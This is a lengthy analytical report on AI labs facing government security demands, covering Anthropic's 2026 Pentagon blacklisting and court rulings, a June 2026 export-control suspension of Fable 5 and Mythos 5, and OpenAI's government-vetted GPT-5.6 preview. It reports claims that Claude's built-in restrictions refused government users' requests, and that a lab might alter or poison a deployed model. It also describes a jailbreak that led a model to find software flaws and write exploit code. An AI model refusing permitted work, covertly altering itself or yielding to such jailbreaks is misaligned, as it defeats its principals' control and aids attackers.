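For years the public had only a censored version of the appeal ruling, published in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. Yahoo asked the court to release the file in June 2013, after the Snowden leaks. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* dates the release of more than 1,500 pages to September 2014 and the rest of the released documents to May 2016, over eight years after Yahoo first refused. The file contains both sides' arguments and a judge's reasons, and no comparable record exists for the companies that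 agreed in October 2001.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but did not know the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple had already given investigators the data it held on its own servers. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the erase function and let a computer try passcodes quickly. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

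The order gave Apple five business days to object. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter refusing to build what he called a back door, and Apple's lawyers asked the court to cancel the order. They argued that Congress had never given courts this power. They also said the work would take six to ten staff up to four weeks and create a tool that other governments would demand. Within days, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case, but that ruling did not bind the court in California.

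The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the government said it had the data and dropped the case. The Brooklyn case ended the following month, when someone supplied the passcode. Apple paid no penalty, and no higher court has decided whether the Act authorizes such orders.

The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had not exhausted its options before going to court. The head of one FBI technical unit knew of a contractor that was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution, but another unit did not ask the first for help until shortly before the filing. The time it took to argue the case let the FBI discover that it did not need Apple, though Apple's refusal did not cause the breakthrough. The FBI never told Apple how the contractor got in, so Apple could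 not fix the flaw.

Unlike the others, this dispute could be followed by outsiders as it happened, because the order and the legal briefs were public and a House committee questioned both the FBI director and Apple's general counsel within two weeks. Apple never disobeyed a binding order, because it objected within the time the judge allowed. A lab that receives an export control letter gets no comparable period to object before the letter binds it.

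### Why these cases are known

These disputes all became public through accident or conflict. Journalists and Snowden exposed the phone programme, and Qwest's story surfaced in a criminal trial. Yahoo's file came out because of the same leaks, while the government chose to make its case against Apple in public. Requests that a company granted quietly, or that officials dropped after a lawyer asked an awkward question, mostly left no public trace. Company G is known only because someone leaked the draft that mentions it. The inspector general counted more than 100 American companies that had relationships with the NSA.

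The well-known cases probably overstate how often a security request ends in a lawsuit or scandal. They could also understate how often officials punish a refusal, because a company that loses classified work may not be allowed to say so. Nobody can use them to estimate how likely a refusal is to succeed.

The requests also differed from those AI labs now receive. Officials wanted phone companies, Yahoo and Apple to provide something, and a phone company could do so for years without losing customers. A lab that withdraws a model loses revenue and its customers notice the same day, so it has more reason to resist and less chance of keeping its cooperation secret.

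## Can a lab refuse on principle and come out ahead?

Qwest's chief executive claimed that the company lost classified work because he had refused the NSA, but no court decided whether that was true. Anthropic made a similar claim after it refused in February 2026 to let the US military use its AI model Claude without restrictions. President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the penalties and their reasons in the same social media posts, so Anthropic did not need secret files to argue that they had punished it. Two federal courts have ruled on the claim, and one agreed with Anthropic while the other did not.

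### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the military later got a version built for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the relationship. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target without a human decision. The department accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

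Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military staff typed into Claude and could not alter or shut down a model the department had installed.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against department policy.

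Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February.

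At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal findings the next day under both supply-chain statutes. In its appeals brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received one of the written determinations on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

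The announcements did not end the talks at once. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of surveillance and war, while a software company answers to its owners. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their prohibitions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation.

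A further concern was that Claude itself might refuse government requests. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote, and built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Nobody can fully inspect a model to learn what else it might refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be sure what it can rely on.

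Amodei's first argument to the department was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would do little to protect Americans from the uses that worried Anthropic most. The company also denied wanting a say in military operations. It had never objected to a particular one, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

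Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supported Anthropic in the Washington appeal. Their signatories included former service secretaries, retired officers, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only one supporting the government.

Both sides accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, and the government's argument is a good reason to do so. It is a much weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur, because a firm that evades in Scholz's game does so secretly, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract. The government's best answer is that cancelling its own agreement would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, replied that Michael's memo had not given this reason and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

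### When does pressure become coercion?

The First Amendment lets officials criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

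The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the gun lobby. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it dropped gun groups. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. Their test was whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant evidence includes the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals court later gave Vullo immunity from damages, so the NRA received no money.

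These cases qualify the usual rule that a company has little to challenge until officials issue a formal order. A clear enough threat can be unlawful even if it comes by phone. But the company that receives it is in a much better position to sue than anyone else. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts could not sue, because the users had not shown that the officials caused the removals. Customers of a lab that quietly gives in would face a similar problem.

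Hegseth's ultimatum set a deadline and named two penalties, at least one of which he had the power to impose. It is harder to say whether he was trying to suppress speech. A company that rejects a contract term is making a business decision, and a government buyer can normally insist on its terms and go elsewhere if a seller refuses. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health charities to adopt its policy against prostitution as a condition of funding. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), supporting Anthropic, argued that the Pentagon's conditions likewise reached beyond the relevant contracts.

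The case therefore depended on whether the government had punished Anthropic's refusal or its criticism. This was hard to determine because Amodei had put both in the same public statement.

### The California rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sends challenges under the two statutes to different ones. On 9 March it asked Lin's court to block the two social media orders and the designation under section 3252, which covers national security systems. The same day, it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the designation under section 4713, the wider purchasing law.

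On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Chambers. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could seek an emergency appeal. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington judges had ruled.

Under the test in Lin's final ruling, filed on 27 August, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties, and the government then had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. She found that the government could not prove this. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The department had worked under the two prohibitions for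 years, and nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

The government also narrowed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates to the model. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version, although the department tests each version and decides when to install it. Lin thought the government's other actions showed it did not believe in the danger. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat, and officials kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards.

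She found procedural failures as well. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the discussion of less intrusive measures that section 3252 requires. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

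### The Washington rulings

The appeals judges were more cautious from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they reviewed it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

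On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) set out the timeline he relied on. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still signed the 2025 agreement. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as "flourishes" on a contract dispute.

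Katsas also rejected the claim that Anthropic had been denied a fair hearing. The department had relied on section 4713's exception for urgent cases, and he found that it had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and then a fair chance to respond. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the measures before her because the government had shown no urgency.

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 is limited to an "adversary", and Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its operation, which gave the government a broader basis to act. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that even section 4713 did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic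 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The burden of proof, not the wording, helps explain the disagreement about retaliation. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it had not. Katsas better explains why the department acted when it did, since the refusal came at the end of a deadline Hegseth had set. Lin better explains how far the department went. If it had only wanted a supplier without restrictions, it would have had no need to ban its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and Michael's memo lists the company's press statements as a reason. But the contractor ban was not before the Washington judges.

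Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses him from giving advance notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they suggest that the government's victory is not secure.

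### Why judges defer on military purchases

A government has far more freedom when it buys software than when it regulates it, and it can refuse to deal with a company for many reasons that would not justify a fine or a ban. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess predictions about security, which depend on expertise and sometimes on secret information. A mistaken ruling for the company could leave the military with a tool it does not trust during a war, while a mistaken ruling for the government costs one company money.

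Lin accepted that she owed officials deference, but held that they still needed some evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models. When she asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin also held that the measures went beyond purchasing, because a public blacklist deters other companies and affects business that has nothing to do with the military.

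This distinction could help a lab that receives an emergency demand to withdraw a model. The government is then acting as a regulator, so it cannot defend itself by citing a buyer's freedom to choose. The lab would still have to show that officials were punishing its speech, and it would have less access to the courts than Anthropic had under the purchasing law.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to the terms it published, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. As further safeguards, OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep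 control of its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances.

Public criticism followed, and within days OpenAI announced additions to the contract. The additions stated that the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a further agreement to use it.

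In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The two companies had different views of where protection comes from. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban on two uses, but it had no technical means of enforcing one. OpenAI accepted broader wording and kept more control over how its system operates. That control might stop some misuse that a contract would not. Outsiders cannot tell which approach protects better because they cannot inspect either company's military work. If existing law permits a kind of surveillance that Anthropic considers dangerous, a clause tied to that law will not prevent it. OpenAI later obtained additions that addressed part of this problem, and it kept its contract.

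### What the refusal cost and what it changed

The split rulings leave Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon but not from the rest of the government.

| Government action | Effect on Anthropic | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | No federal agency could use its products | Lin ruled for Anthropic |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | No military contractor could do any business with it | Lin ruled for Anthropic |
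| Designation under section 3252 | It could not supply national security systems | Lin ruled for Anthropic |
| Designation under section 4713 | The department and its contractors could not use Claude in the department's systems | The appeals court ruled for the government; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are the company's own forecasts, and the injunction kept most of the measures from taking full effect. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

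The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. Still, the growth shows that a lab with many commercial customers can survive a public fight with the Pentagon if a court quickly limits the damage. A smaller lab that depended on defence contracts might have had to settle before any judge ruled.

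The September ruling renewed the pressure on Anthropic's customers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors should consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That might be simpler than proving that Claude played no part in their military work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and makes contractors less certain of their position. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but any supplier with usage restrictions has reason to share the concern.

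Anthropic kept some bargaining power because parts of the government still wanted its technology. In April it released Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to selected partners. According to press reports cited by Lin, the NSA began using it that month, even though the agency is part of the department that had just designated Anthropic a security risk. Amodei also met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. The NSA's interest did not repair Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon, and Michael was still ruling out the company's return in October.

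The lawsuits revealed far more than a private settlement would have. The department filed its whole administrative record in open court, including the emails between Michael and Amodei, so outsiders can follow the negotiation almost draft by draft. If Anthropic had accepted the clause in January, outsiders would probably have learned little about the two disputed uses or why the department wanted them.

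Anthropic's refusal did not produce a rule on military AI. Neither court decided whether the armed forces should use AI for mass surveillance or let it choose human targets. Hegseth's January order still directs officials to demand "any lawful use" from every AI supplier, and Lin's ruling does not prevent them from rejecting a company that refuses. The clearest change in the terms for military AI came when OpenAI added the limits on domestic surveillance to its contract, after the refusal had drawn public attention to the issue.

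## What happened in June 2026 when one lab resisted an urgent demand and another accepted one?

In June 2026 the government wanted Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from all its customers, a broader demand than in the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, which was about what one customer could do with Claude. Anthropic argued, and the Commerce Department issued it an export control directive. Less than two weeks after making that demand, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model it had not yet released. OpenAI agreed, and its model reached the public in July without any formal order.

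### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme that lets trusted organisations use its strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

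The government knew the release was coming. A person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*) that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said only that Anthropic had announced the date several times and officials had not objected. According to Lawrence, officials had also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier.

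Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Several weeks earlier, the company had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Nolan cites a *Washington Post* report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion.

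Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access when officials asked. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*) that it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without such a threat. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

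On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. In this account, which comes from sources familiar with Amazon, the warning was almost accidental. A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

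At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Commerce nevertheless restricted only Anthropic's models, and an administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

### Two versions of 12 June

No one disputes the main events of Friday 12 June. Officials told Anthropic to act on the jailbreak, Anthropic replied that the finding was minor, and the models stayed online until Commerce sent its order.

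An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), almost three hours after that deadline would have passed. It barred access by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

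The two sides disagree about most of what happened in between. The officials' version below includes a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Apart from that post and Anthropic's statements, most of the claims come from unnamed people.

| | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
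|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officials talked to the company for hours from early Friday | The government gave no warning before the 90-minute deadline |
| Demand | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take the models down |
| Evidence | A trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak | The first call gave no details of the threat, and the government later offered only verbal evidence |
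| Anthropic's answer | Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused to fix it | The company said the finding was narrow but never refused to fix it |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and unreachable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

Some of these contradictions may be smaller than they look. Anthropic had heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, so it could have known about the flaw without knowing why the government considered it a national security threat. Officials may also have taken Anthropic's argument about how serious the flaw was as a refusal to fix it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking recalled Anthropic's opening position as "this is not a real issue", which is close to what Anthropic says it argued.

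The two accounts of when the talks began are harder to reconcile. The 90-minute deadline came at the end of a failed negotiation if officials had already pressed the company for hours, but it was an opening ultimatum if they had not. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

One source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". No published account describes Anthropic offering to suspend Fable 5 for a day or two while it checked the finding. Such an offer would have harmed the company much less than the order did, though nobody can know whether officials would have accepted it.

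### What was the order for?

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. In his letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. It was unclear how they had learned of this or which organisation they had in mind. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

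If that suspicion drove the decision, fixing Fable 5 on Friday afternoon might not have prevented the order, because the suspected access was to a different model. Anthropic also could not have addressed the suspicion, because nobody had raised it with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, gave Congress another explanation in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

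### From impasse to withdrawal

Anthropic obeyed the order and publicly criticised it the same evening. It said applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier lab. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Quartz (2026) reported that on Saturday Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. Technical staff flew to Washington and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

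Meanwhile, pressure on the government grew. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 80 security specialists had signed by Sunday, and the total later reached nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. A congressional letter to Lutnick on 18 June said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Politicians in France and Britain complained that Washington could switch off technology their hospitals and companies relied on.

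On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, writing to Brown that appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

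Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return to everyone waiting for it. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad, so officials kept some influence over who received the model after their legal order ended.

### Anthropic's tests and the new safeguard

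Anthropic described its repairs in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company first checked whether the jailbreak had given users anything they could not get elsewhere. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

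Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside specialists who knew the evidence largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, did not think the findings were unique to Anthropic's models. Administration officials described something far more serious, telling Lawrence that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

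The tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further, which an official has to consider when deciding whether to wait. Anthropic responds that the technique only bypassed safeguards on requests that are probably harmless and are blocked as a precaution, and that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour.

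Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and an older model handles the blocked requests. That figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

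According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when a senior official accused Anthropic of recklessness. That assessment is also somewhat at odds with the testimony of Kessler, who named CAISI as the body that assesses these risks. CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong and still considered the remaining risk too high, but Kessler's reported answers don't show that it did.

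### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and send them its threat reports before publication.
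- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other labs towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years. Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

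Lutnick's letter listed the terms more briefly. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

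That clause gives the promises more force than a voluntary pledge normally has. Yet Anthropic's published version sets no deadline for reporting a jailbreak and specifies no amount of computing power. Without these details, Anthropic would struggle to prove it had complied, and Commerce could easily decide it had not. The vagueness might also help the company, since officials cannot accuse it of missing a deadline.

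### OpenAI's limited preview

Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model* reports that OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to government agencies for about a month before launching it, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington in early June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that these briefings began before Anthropic took its models offline.

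The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser then asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small group of partners. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who had imposed the controls on Anthropic. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Tom's Hardware that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing it without approval (*OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*).

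Altman told staff the same day that a limited preview was the best route to a wide release. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public, calling it voluntary and saying that it sent officials customers' names and received feedback.

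The preview began on Friday 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the process anyway because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while officials worked out a repeatable procedure.

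CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) that the testers would find things and OpenAI would either fix them or explain why it considered the behaviour good. OpenAI made "many changes" this way, but Altman gave no examples.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 publicly. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The denial agrees with the executive order, which rules out mandatory licences, but is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

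### Eighteen days against thirteen

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Product when officials intervened | Fable 5 public for three days; Mythos 5 with selected partners | GPT-5.6 not yet released |
| Form of the demand | Phone calls, then a formal order with criminal penalties | Informal request |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody for 14 days, then more than 100 US institutions for Mythos 5 only | A small group whose names the government had seen |
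| Length | 18 days of export controls (12 to 30 June) | 13 days of limited preview (26 June to 9 July) |
| Changes to the product | A new classifier, with its effect and drawbacks published | "Many changes", not described |
| Terms afterwards | Published commitments, which Commerce may enforce by bringing back the controls | A stated intention to help develop a repeatable release process |

The five-day difference depends on where the count starts. Fable 5's users waited until 1 July, and some of Anthropic's partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The count for OpenAI leaves out the month of briefings before the preview, though Anthropic also spent weeks testing with the government before its launch. The difference in disruption is much clearer, because Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people had begun to use, while OpenAI had to postpone one that most people had never seen.

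Officials may have learned as much from OpenAI as from Anthropic, and probably with less effort, but people outside the talks learned much less. Anthropic published its objections, its test results and its promises, and members of Congress questioned Kessler about the order. OpenAI's arrangement produced a blog post, some leaked remarks and an interview. The public does not know what officials found in GPT-5.6, what OpenAI changed, or whether the government turned any customer down.

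### Does posture explain the difference?

According to Lawrence, officials at Commerce, Treasury and the White House blamed Anthropic's posture for the order and believed the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

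These officials also had a drastic decision to defend, and blaming the company made that easier. When Kessler explained the order to Congress, he cited the risk of spreading the model and did not mention Anthropic's attitude. If that risk was the reason, a more deferential answer on Friday might have changed little. If officials were instead reacting to Anthropic's tone, they used a power meant for military and security risks to punish a company for arguing.

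Both labs gave the government access before release, objected publicly to how officials were handling new models, and defended some of the behaviour that testers questioned. OpenAI had these arguments while its model was still in testing, whereas Anthropic had them on a Friday afternoon, after its model was public and officials had Amazon's report.

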